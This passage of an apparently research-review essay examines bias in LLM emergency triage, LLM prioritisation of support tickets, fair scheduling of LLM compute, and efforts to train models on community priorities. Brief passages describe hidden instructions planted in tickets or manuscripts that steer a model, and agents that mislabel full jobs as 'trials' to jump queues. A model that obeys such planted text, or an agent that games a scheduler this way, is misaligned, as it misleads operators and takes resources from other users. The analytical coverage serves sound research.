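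The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and the imitation is imperfect. Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that they tested a model's reaction to records and did not observe nurses at work. The average difference in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of a level, too small to matter to most individual patients.

A common way of comparing groups would have missed DeepSeek's bias. Young and Matthews compared its levels with later hospital admissions and found a gap between the sexes of only 0.013, so women and men given the same level were nearly equally likely to be admitted. That check compares real women with real men, who arrive with different illnesses, whereas the swap compares each patient with an otherwise identical one of the other sex. Doctors also decide whom to admit, so if they took women's symptoms less seriously, the admissions data could hide the same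 bias in the model.

### Consistent and still biased

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on 352 visits by children. They first asked for each child's urgency level five times with the same prompt, and seven of the models gave identical answers every time. They then added one phrase at a time about the child's circumstances, although the prompt said to ignore such details unless they directly changed clinical urgency. Two of those seven models, MedGemma-27B-IT and GPT-OSS-120B, changed the level in about 41% of cases.

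A model can rank people consistently and still be biased if it applies the same penalty every time. Suppose three patients have severity scores of 9, 8 and 7, and the model takes two points off anyone whose record labels them a frequent visitor. If the second patient has that label, her score drops to 6 and she moves to last place. The model will produce this order on every run, and its pairwise answers will never contradict each other, so only a test that removes the label will reveal the penalty.

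The 41% overstates the bias, because the researchers compared each altered record with one that had no such phrase, and even harmless phrases changed the levels. When the researchers added that the child spoke English, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed 19% of its answers. Comparing opposite phrases with each other is more informative, as in this table for the same model.

| Added phrase | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
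|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |

In this model, most signs of hardship moved a child up and signs of comfort moved a child down. Substance use was an exception. It led to more changes in both directions than its absence did, and most of those changes lowered the child's urgency.

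### Labels that carry stigma

None of these tests shows whether a change of level would have hurt anyone. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in an October 2026 article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. According to UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), all three open models in the study were well above chance at picking that patient when the records were neutral.

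The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail, making 221,556 comparisons in all. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that labeling a patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals. That label made models switch to the patient who did not deteriorate in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates for any model at either hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

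Stigmatising wording set patients back in the line more than neutral wording did in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. But the two versions did not always state the same facts. One pair compared a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid addiction with one who had injected heroin that day. This makes the models look worse, since a recent injection is, if anything, a reason to see someone sooner.

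Judging by outcomes is better than counting flips, but it does not prove that the labels carry no information, because the researchers attached them to patients already known to have deteriorated. If frequent visitors in general deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that moved them down would fail this test but might still be right more often than not in a real waiting room. To find out whether the labels carry information, researchers would have to compare patients who really had the history with patients who did not.

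In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the tone of a patient's note. In one version, the patient "still has 10/10 pain", and in the other he is "insisting" on it. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Sentences that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. The patient's name, age, sex and race had far less effect than the wording.

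The study measured treatment rather than places in a queue, and its scoring assumed that more treatment is better. For sickle cell pain, the top score went to a hydromorphone dose four times as large as the next option, and some doctors might reasonably hesitate to give that much. The main tests also ran with the models' reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

### What the remedies cost

Hiding personal details works best in the simplest tests. When Young and Matthews removed name, sex and age, Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as the rate when they asked an identical question twice. Its agreement with the nurses' levels fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, but only to 1.25 when they left age in. Age is hard to leave out because chest pain is more alarming at 70 than at 20. A hospital also can't delete a psychiatric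 history if that history is why the patient came in.

An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore the details. Aljohani and colleagues did this in their prompt, and large shifts remained. They did not run the same cases without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

Asking models to reason step by step has produced conflicting results. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, it narrowed GPT-4o-mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. In the larger audit, it raised the flip rate in four of the five models. The results may differ because of the models or because of the measures, since extra flips in opposite directions cancel out in a group's average. Accuracy fell in both studies. Kappa dropped by between 0.13 and 0.59 across Young and Matthews's five models, and GPT-4o's kappa on the Boston records dropped from 0.56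 to 0.49 or 0.39, depending on the prompt.

A hospital could also run every patient through the model as both a man and a woman and average the answers. If the male version gets level 2 and the female version gets level 3, the patient gets 2.5 whichever sex is listed. The hospital would then need a rule for whether 2.5 means level 2 or level 3. Covering two sexes and six racial groups would take 12 queries per patient. Averaging would also erase any medically justified differences between the sexes. Young and Matthews describe this approach but did not include it among the four they tested, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

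Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of stigmatising language by having models rewrite the notes in neutral terms before deciding. This helped less than giving the models more time to reason, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. A separate detection tool might do better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task classified intensive-care notes with 97.2% accuracy, and 97.9% at a second health system. Staff could then reword the flagged sentences themselves, though the study did not test how this would affect a patient's priority.

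Training the triage model itself gave the best result among the open models. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 written cases with the triage levels nurses had assigned. After training, an added phrase changed 5.3% of the model's answers, down from 16.0%. The model still responded to medically important additions, raising the urgency every time they added that a child was having a seizure, compared with 85.8% of the time before training. They also report good results on 245 handbook-style cases from outside the hospital, but the training data included 245 cases of the same kind, possibly the same ones.

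A model trained on the triage levels that nurses assigned also learns the nurses' habits, as the models trained in Bordeaux and Boston showed. Guerra-Adames and colleagues eliminated the gap between the sexes by retraining their model on records stripped of every sign of the patient's sex. A hospital could do the same, but to remove other habits it would have to know in advance which ones to look for.

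## Support tickets and computing time

In a typical support system, a language model reads each ticket and assigns it a priority level. Staff handle the highest-priority tickets first and take tickets of equal priority in order of arrival. *TickIt* (2025) describes a version at the cloud provider Volcano Engine, where a model decides which tickets to escalate. Customers write their own tickets, so they all have a reason to sound urgent.

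### A rule that rewards anger

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a written priority rule for support tickets. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if they want something done, and 2 if they can't use the product or money is at stake. Anger and gold or enterprise status each add a point, up to a maximum of 4. In one invented ticket, an enterprise customer wants to change an email address, mentions that they can still log in, and demands escalation "NOW". That ticket scores 3, while a calm free-tier customer who is locked out scores 2 and waits longer.

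Tone and customer value change priority here because the model's rule includes them. A company might want that, since angry customers leave and large customers pay more. But customers who learn of the rule have a reason to act angry.

Jev 1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, performed best, with a median accuracy of 87.4% across several wordings of the rule. With reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B scored 67.0% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.1%. Always picking the most common level would score 33.8%. Jev added the points for anger and customer tier correctly. Its mistakes came from overrating the urgency of requests where nothing was blocked and no money was at stake, even though no sender was trying to fool it. Its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording of the rule.

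These tickets came from templates, and a small model trained on similar ones answered every question correctly. Real tickets are harder. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) cites earlier work in which advanced methods barely passed 50% on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Critical tickets are also rare, so there are few examples to train a model on.

### When everyone writes "urgent"

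The benchmark includes five complaints of increasing severity: a typo in a menu, a slow page, failed exports, a customer who can't log in, and a whole team locked out two hours before payroll. Their correct levels run from 0 to 4. Suppose a model scores each ticket separately and adds two levels to any ticket containing the word "urgent", up to a maximum of 4. If all five senders use the word, the scores become 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Arrival order then decides between the three tickets tied at 4, so the locked-out team could be served third.

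If the model compares the tickets in pairs instead, both tickets in each pair contain the word "urgent", so it gives neither an advantage. The locked-out team wins all four of its comparisons, the customer who can't log in wins three, and so on down to the typo, which wins none. The five tickets always share ten wins, so one can gain a win only if another loses one. With separate scores, all five could reach level 4 even if staff had time for only two.

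*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) applies this idea to patients' messages. A model estimates the probability that message B should come before message A, then does the same with the messages swapped. The higher probability decides which message ranks first. Comparing the messages both ways reduces the effect of the order in which they are presented to the model.

Comparison doesn't stop every kind of gaming. A sender may still gain by being the only one to write "urgent" or by falsely claiming to be locked out. Rankings also don't show how serious the tickets are overall. If five customers report total outages, one of them still comes last, whereas a manager who saw five tickets at level 4 would know to call in more staff. A service could therefore use levels to plan staffing and comparisons to order the tickets within a crowded level.

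### Tone, threats and hidden instructions

Few researchers have directly tested whether a threat to complain changes a ticket's priority. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, includes the prompt used to label customers' messages by urgency. In the prompt's examples, "Cannot order, payment failed" gets an urgency score of 1, while a message from a customer who needs to pay immediately and threatens to complain gets a 3. The second customer also has a deadline, so the examples don't isolate the effect of the threat, but a model that imitated them could still learn to give threatening messages higher priority.

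The evidence on writing style is better, though it concerns compensation. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite US financial complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, and told them to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in how often the models awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Changing relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style.

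Individual complainants were treated less consistently. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time, which is substantial given that few complaints lead to any payment. Some rewrites changed the facts, and two outside models flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of all rewrites. But decisions still differed among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

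Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social position by 94% and 87%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more stable. A support service could try the same with tickets, unless its rule gives points for anger, which the rewriting would remove.

A hidden instruction in a support ticket, such as "mark this critical", is a plausible risk. The closest evidence comes from peer review, where *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that concealed text can almost entirely control a model's review.

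### Auditing the priorities

A company can't have people check every ticket, so it may use a second model to grade the first one's decisions. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how many human checks such a system needs. The paper compares three ways of sorting support tickets into five priority levels: GPT-5-nano with a short prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt for detailed analysis, and GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 also graded the results, and human verdicts were available for about 10% of them.

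If the grading model is biased towards the worse option, collecting more of its grades only increases confidence in the wrong choice. Ao and colleagues correct for this by adding the average gap between human and model grades to the model's average grade. People are more likely to check some tickets than others, so the method weights each gap by 1 divided by the ticket's chance of being checked. If a ticket had a one in ten chance, its gap counts ten times, to represent similar tickets that nobody checked.

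The auditing method picked GPT-5-nano in all 40 trials. This is good evidence for the method but weak evidence of how well the models prioritised tickets. All three options scored about 0.85 for accuracy, and GPT-5-nano won because the final score penalised long answers. The accuracy measure also gave 0.8 of a point for a ticket placed one level off, although a ticket placed one level too low waits behind everything on the level above. A score of 0.85 is therefore possible with only a quarter of tickets on the right level and the rest one level off.

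In another test, with GPT-5-nano, serving tickets by priority instead of arrival order raised the share that met their deadlines from 94% to 99.5%. The deadlines depended on priority, so the test's design favoured the priority queue.

Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum audit rate for every segment, such as each language or customer tier. Otherwise a company could audit 10% of its tickets overall and never check one from a free-tier customer.

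### Sharing access to a model

Computing time also runs short, and the requesters are often programs. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a case on April 15, 2026, in which 11 Claude Code agents shared one access key and one network connection. Three of them crashed, and the other eight survived because they happened to space out their requests. The paper's remedy is a scheduler, a program that decides whose request runs next. Here an ordinary program rations access to a language model. Researchers have studied much less how language models ration computing resources among users or other agents.

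Many systems serve requests in order of arrival, which lets one client flood the queue. Providers often respond by limiting each client's requests per minute, but such limits hold clients back even when the machine is idle. Requests also vary in size. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, therefore proposed counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Their Virtual Token Counter works as follows:

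1. Each client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the machine has room, the scheduler finds the waiting client with the lowest counter and starts that client's oldest request.
3. The scheduler charges the client for every token in the request, and charges more for every token in the reply as the model produces it.
4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest one among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.

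Suppose an input token counts as 1 and an output token as 2, and the machine serves one request at a time. Each of client A's requests has 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, so it adds 2,000 to A's counter. Each of client B's has 100 and 50, so it adds 200 to B's counter. After A's first request, B gets ten in a row before their counters are level. If client C arrives after B's sixth, its counter starts at 1,200 to match B's. If it started at zero, C would benefit from having been absent, because it would get every turn until it caught up.

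Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. If two clients both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in what they receive is at most

2 × max(*w*ᵢ*L*, *w*ₒ*M*),

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ₒ are the charges for an input and an output token, *L* is the longest allowed input, and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the machine's memory. With room for 10,000 tokens, as in some of their tests, and an output charge of 2, the gap can't exceed 40,000, whether the clients have been waiting for a minute or a week. No scheduler that keeps the machine busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee less than half of that.

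### Other definitions of a fair share

Later schedulers keep the idea of fair sharing but measure the shares differently.

| Scheduler | What counts as fair | Who goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Token Counter | Waiting clients have received similar amounts of service, measured in tokens | The client with the lowest counter |
| Justitia | Each agent finishes about as soon as it would with a constant equal share | The agent that would finish first under equal sharing |
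| Equinox | Clients are level on a mix of service received and machine use | The client with the lowest combined score |
| Duru | Each agent is delayed no more than equal sharing would delay it | The agent furthest behind its equal share |

In *Justitia*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that users care about when their job finishes, not their share of the machine at each moment. Suppose two agents each need the whole machine for ten minutes. If they share it equally, both finish after 20 minutes. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after ten minutes and the second still finishes after 20. In a test with 300 agents, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5% compared with the Virtual Token Counter. 92% of agents finished no later, while the worst-affected took 26% longer.

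Justitia also charges for memory. While a model writes, it stores the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the charge for a request with *p* input and *d* output tokens is *pd* + *d*²/2. With 1,000 input tokens, going from 100 to 1,000 output tokens raises the charge about 14-fold. Under the token charges in the earlier example, it would rise only 2.5-fold. The scheduler has to predict the memory charge from the text of the request, and its predictions were off by 53% on average. It still worked well despite errors, but a requester might gain by making a large job look small.

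Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, object that clients with equal token counts can wait for very different lengths of time. Equinox keeps one counter for the user's experience and another for how efficiently the machine runs. The user's counter rises by

(input + 4 × output) / (1 + 0.1 × time),

where time is the wait plus the predicted running time. A request with 100 input and 50 output tokens adds 300 if it takes almost no time, but 150 if the time is 10 units, so a client who has waited longer gets priority sooner. The scheduler then combines the two counters using weights that the operator chooses. Wei and colleagues give the user's counter more weight, but an operator that cared mostly about busy machines could do the opposite.

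Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, studied agents that call a model many times to finish one task. Their scheduler, Duru, measures time because small delays add up over these calls and the time a token takes depends on what else is running. Suppose a job would take 10 minutes alone and four agents share one machine. Equal sharing would stretch the job to 40 minutes. If it takes 60, its normalised slowdown is 60/40, or 1.5, and Duru moves it up the queue. An agent's helpers split its share, so the agent gains nothing by starting more of them, although a user could still gain by starting several separate jobs.

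Lee and colleagues also found that increasing total throughput can badly slow a few requesters. One existing method keeps an agent's data in memory while the agent uses other tools, which avoids repeated work. On one set of recorded tasks, it processed up to 3.5 times as much as first come, first served. But the 99th-percentile slowdown, which only the worst-served 1% of agents exceeded, rose from 3.5 to 25.5. Across its tests, Duru reduced this slowdown by an average of 44.4% compared with leading systems, with throughput between 91.8% and 127.4% of theirs.

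With all four schedulers, someone must still decide whether clients deserve equal shares. The Virtual Token Counter can give a client double weight, which counts that client's tokens at half the usual rate and so doubles the client's service. Commercial providers sell such advantages. Lee and colleagues list six tiers of service, from dedicated machines to discounted batch processing, so even before any fairness rule applies, who waits often depends on what each client pays.

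### Language models as allocators of compute

Jadhav (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, had language models schedule between 10 and 100 supercomputer jobs and compared their schedules with those from methods including a conventional optimiser, "first come, first served" and "shortest job first". Jadhav reports that the models balanced goals such as short waits and fairness well, but that their reasoning took considerable computation.

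Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, asked GPT-4o to divide a budget among four phases of a programming task: planning, breaking the task down, writing code and refining it. With half the usual budget, GPT-4o's own division preserved 88.1% of the quality achieved without a limit. This rose to 94.4% when GPT-4o only estimated how much each phase would benefit from more money and an algorithm calculated the division. On a question-answering task, the algorithm's almost equal split beat GPT-4o's own division by 9.5 points. These results support using models to estimate the benefits of spending and an algorithm to allocate the budget, but the phases were parts of one job, so no requester lost out to another.

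In the closest test with separate recipients, Shi and colleagues had models share out tasks among smaller models in a simulated town. Every model shared the work less equally than random choice did. General ability was a poor guide to how well a model allocated tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chatbot leaderboard but ranked 13th and 19th of 20 at allocation. The allocators had no quotas to follow, and almost no research has tested whether a coordinating model would respect quotas among rival users, or whom it would favour if it didn't.

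*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that the system, rather than the model, should enforce each agent's limits, as operating systems do for programs. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies this to an agent that delegates work, so that its helpers' limits can't add up to more than its own budget. This limits the total, but the delegating agent could still give one helper 90% of the budget for no good reason.

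*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) suggests that short trial runs on supercomputers should get priority, but warns that an agent could label its full-scale work a "trial" to move up the queue. A strict time limit on trials would remove most of the benefit of mislabeling.

### Claims a machine can check

Ordinary algorithms ration most computing time, partly because they are faster than language models. Justitia makes a scheduling decision in less than 10 milliseconds, while Jev, which is fast for a language model, took 233 milliseconds to answer a request about a ticket. Using a language model to decide who may use a language model would also consume some of the computing time being rationed.

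Measurement probably matters more. A scheduler counts tokens itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the client's report. In one test, Lee and colleagues estimated how long a job would have taken if it had run alone, with an average error of about 2%. Nobody can measure so precisely how much a failed export harms a customer. The main evidence is a message from that customer, which a person or a program has to read.

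A company can check some of what customers claim. If a customer reports being locked out, login records may confirm it. In TypedBench, Jev was at least 99% accurate when it only had to read a system log and apply a simple rule about whether to alert an engineer. An ordinary program could apply that rule too. A support service could therefore have the model identify what the customer claims and check it against the records before awarding any points.

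Token counts measure use, not need. The basic Virtual Token Counter would give equal shares to a hospital's triage assistant and a video game's chatbot. An operator could give the hospital more weight, but would have to know in advance which clients matter most. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a scheduler for emergency management that judges urgency from the content of each request and serves the most urgent first. It could put the hospital ahead without a preset weight, but it would also give the game's developer a reason to exaggerate the urgency of its requests.

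## Can training give a model people's priorities?

If an operator weights its clients, supporters of the learned-preference view would take the weights from the choices of the people affected. Researchers did this before they could use language models for it. WeBuildAI, a system from 2019, recommended which organisations should receive surplus food from 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients each built a model of their own priorities, mainly by comparing possible recipients in pairs. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for a higher place in a ranking, and a dispatcher made the final choice.

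Freedman and colleagues applied the idea to kidney exchange, where patients swap donors if their own willing donors are incompatible. They turned survey answers about eight patient profiles into Bradley–Terry scores. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants. It then used the scores only to choose among sets of swaps that reached that number, so the survey answers could change who got a kidney but not how many people did.

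Both systems used a short list of facts and produced scores that people could inspect. A language model can also read free text. Developers can try to give it a community's priorities by describing them in the prompt, showing it example decisions, or fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the choices in a training set.

Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of computing power, so Dickerson and colleagues and *Fair Like Us?* both used low-rank adapters. Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The developer leaves each matrix *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in both studies, *B* is 4,096 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,096, so the developer trains only about 262,000 numbers.

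### Describing the priorities

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tried to steer small models through 62 invented triage scenarios. Each scenario tested one of six "decision-maker attributes":

- protocol focus, or keeping to the rules even when that seems wasteful
- fairness
- risk aversion
- continuing care, or staying with the current patient
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have behaved well
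- utilitarianism

The scenario writers labelled each answer as high or low on the attribute, and the prompt specified which level the model should aim for. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, matched high targets 79.6% of the time and low targets 76.1% of the time. Without the description, it matched each about 50% of the time.

Hu and colleagues improved on this by also asking for the opposite. To get a high-fairness decision, they collected five answers under a high-fairness prompt and five under a low-fairness prompt, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose three of the first five answers choose patient A and two choose B, while all five in the second set choose A. A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins, even though the model picked A in eight of its ten answers. The method finds the option that the instruction moves the model towards. It raised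 Llama 2 13B's figures to 83.0% and 86.4%, whereas collecting more answers under the target prompt alone did not help. The method did not work for every model. Falcon 7B rose from 38.6% to 48.9% on low targets but fell from 58.3% to 46.5% on high ones.

An institution with a written protocol would care most about the protocol focus attribute, since a low setting means the model should make exceptions. Models followed this attribute most easily, but only three scenarios tested it.

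*DecisionFlow* (2025) later reused the six attribute definitions, and *ALIGN* (2025) let users switch between attribute settings and compare the results. In one *ALIGN* example, a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model chooses to treat the thief first, but with moral desert set to high, it chooses the other person because he has more "moral merit". Steering can therefore make a model put other considerations ahead of need, which Larrey's rule was meant to prevent.

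The best recent evidence comes from Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is *c* times as bad and the probability of an emergency is *p*, the model should send the patient when *pc* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1/(1 + *c*).

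The cut-off is about 9% when *c* = 10 and about 91% when *c* = 1/10. The researchers asked each model for its probability estimate in one conversation and its decision in another, then worked out which value of *c* best explained its decisions across 1,248 written cases.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated values closely, even with minimal reasoning, and so did the DeepSeek V4 models when they used reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted toward those values but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely shifted with reasoning off. An institution therefore has to test whether its own model responds to stated values.

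It could also keep the value of *c* out of the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a sample of local cases, and that software then find the cut-off with the lowest total cost for that model. This works even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as most were, provided it ranks patients well. If a model's estimate is 40% for patients whose true risk is 17%, a hospital that sets *c* at 5 can put the cut-off at 40%.

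These patients did not compete directly. The cost of an unnecessary visit represents whatever the visit takes from others, and one number describes the trade-off. Steering a model may be harder when several values conflict. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 US doctors 50 dilemmas that set patients' autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm and justice against one another. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time in 82% of the dilemmas, and the variation in its answers did not coincide with the doctors' disagreements.

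Most of the models had priorities that an individual doctor could plausibly have. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a weight of 6–13%, compared with about 44% for the doctors as a group. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can adopt different values on demand.

### Showing example decisions

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models which of two patients a doctor should see first. He then showed them 100 of his own decisions and asked again about the same 200 pairs, running each test three times. His Alignment Compliance Index adds the change in agreement with the doctor (*C*) to the change in agreement between runs (*P*):

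index = (*C*after − *C*before) + λ(*P*after − *P*before).

He set the weight λ to 1 and measured agreement by kappa, so a value below 0 is worse than chance.

| Model | Agreement with the doctor | Agreement between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17, then 0.26 | −0.14, then 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23, then 0.14 | 0.26, then 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, then 0.05 | 0.09, then −0.16 | −0.37 |

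Examples helped one model and made two worse. The index can mislead, because a gain in consistency can offset a loss of agreement. When Kohane told GPT-4o to favour whichever patient stood to gain more healthy years of life, its agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its three runs became identical. Its index was 1.07, the highest in the study. An institution would do better to look at changes in agreement and consistency separately.

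Another test used patients from three groups of increasing seriousness. After 81 example comparisons, GPT-4o's agreement with the doctor rose from 0.60 to 0.83. Kohane then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first. The examples lowered GPT-4o's agreement with this standard from 0.25 to 0.17, even though a clinic could have stated the rule in one sentence. The test had only 20 pairs, and one doctor's decisions were the standard throughout.

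Dickerson and colleagues tested whether examples helped models predict people's kidney choices. They used answers from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking and dependants. Eight models saw 20 of a person's choices and had to predict the other 20. With the examples, accuracy rose for four models and fell for the other four, ending between 51% and 64%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 76.6%, and a small neural network reached 82.4%. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict a person's choices, but these models, from 2024 and 2025, made little use of it.

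*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses examples only to show the model how to score an answer on each attribute. The system then compares the scores with a target. This is slower at first, but the system can save the scores and apply a new target without running the model again.

### Fine-tuning on kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 choices from each of the same 132 people, or 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. In a second version of the data, people could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's answer.

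| Method | Two options: before | Two options: after | With coin flip: before | With coin flip: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

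Before training, the models matched people's choices between two options only slightly more often than chance. They chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and the patient with fewer dependants more often, and training narrowed both gaps.

A perfect score was impossible on this test because people disagree and the model had no information about whose choice it was predicting. When the coin flip was available, a neural network fitted to 20 of one person's choices correctly predicted 76.1% of that person's other answers, compared with 66.6% for the network trained on everyone. People seem to have stable priorities that differ from their neighbours', and a single model of the community does not capture those differences.

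Training taught the models to flip coins but not when to flip them. More than 60% of their flips fell on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. In McElfresh and colleagues' experiment with 14 fixed pairs, people flipped in 30% of answers. If the rate was similar here, a model flipping at random would misplace about 70% of its flips, so the trained models may have done little better than chance. Some misses were unavoidable because one person might flip a coin where another would choose.

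### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* compared models with 150 people from an existing study, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each played one of four pirates dividing ten items and said whether their share was acceptable or they would rather swap it. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 agreed least often and the small Phi-4-14B most often, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 61% of the time.

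The table shows how often people and three of the models treated a share as fair. A refusal to swap counted as treating the share as fair.

| What the share guaranteed | People | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other share looks better | 81% | 97% | 82% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the total value | 66% | 64% | 58% | 47% |
| A quarter, if one more item were added | 48% | 21% | 42% | 1% |
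| The best one could secure by making four piles and getting the worst | 46% | 19% | 42% | 1% |
| No envy, if one item left the other share | 39% | 22% | 34% | 4% |

Most models had stricter standards than people. When envy can't be avoided, a strict model would reject compromises that people accept. DeepSeek-70B came close to people's rates in every row but matched individual answers only 63% of the time. A model can therefore correctly estimate how many people would object while misjudging which cases they would object to.

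People's answers depended as much on the question as on their share. They treated their share as fair in 73% of answers when asked whether it was acceptable, but in only 31% when asked whether they wanted to keep it or swap. GPT-5.6 Terra barely changed, from 30% to 26%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 25% to 46%. Training a model on people's answers therefore also trains it on the effects of the survey's wording.

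The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on new divisions. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 72.8%, but Gemma-3-27B's fell from 55.7% to 49.7%. Choosing the most common human answer to each question would have scored 81.4%. *Fair Like Us?* calls the result imitation because the trained Phi-4 answered yes whenever it was asked if a share was acceptable. Most people had said yes, so its score rose even though it no longer distinguished fair shares from unfair ones. When the other shares were visible, Gemma's scores on the same questions were identical to Phi-4's, so it probably did the same.

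This criticism applies less to the kidney models. A model that always named the first patient would have scored about 50%, so a model that scored 76.7% must have used the facts about the patients. The pirates were also judging their own shares, which is a different task from deciding between strangers.

### Prediction and consent

Accurately predicting a community's choices does not give a model the authority to make them, just as an exit poll can predict the winner of an election without putting anyone in office. Some supporters of the learned-preference view would say that a model's decisions are the community's own if it predicts the members' choices as accurately as their disagreements allow. But the 132 people answered a survey about imaginary patients, and none of them agreed that their answers should bind anybody. If a transplant board announced in advance how it would use a survey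 and then adopted the resulting model, the model would get some authority from the board. Its accuracy would be evidence that it did what the board had adopted.

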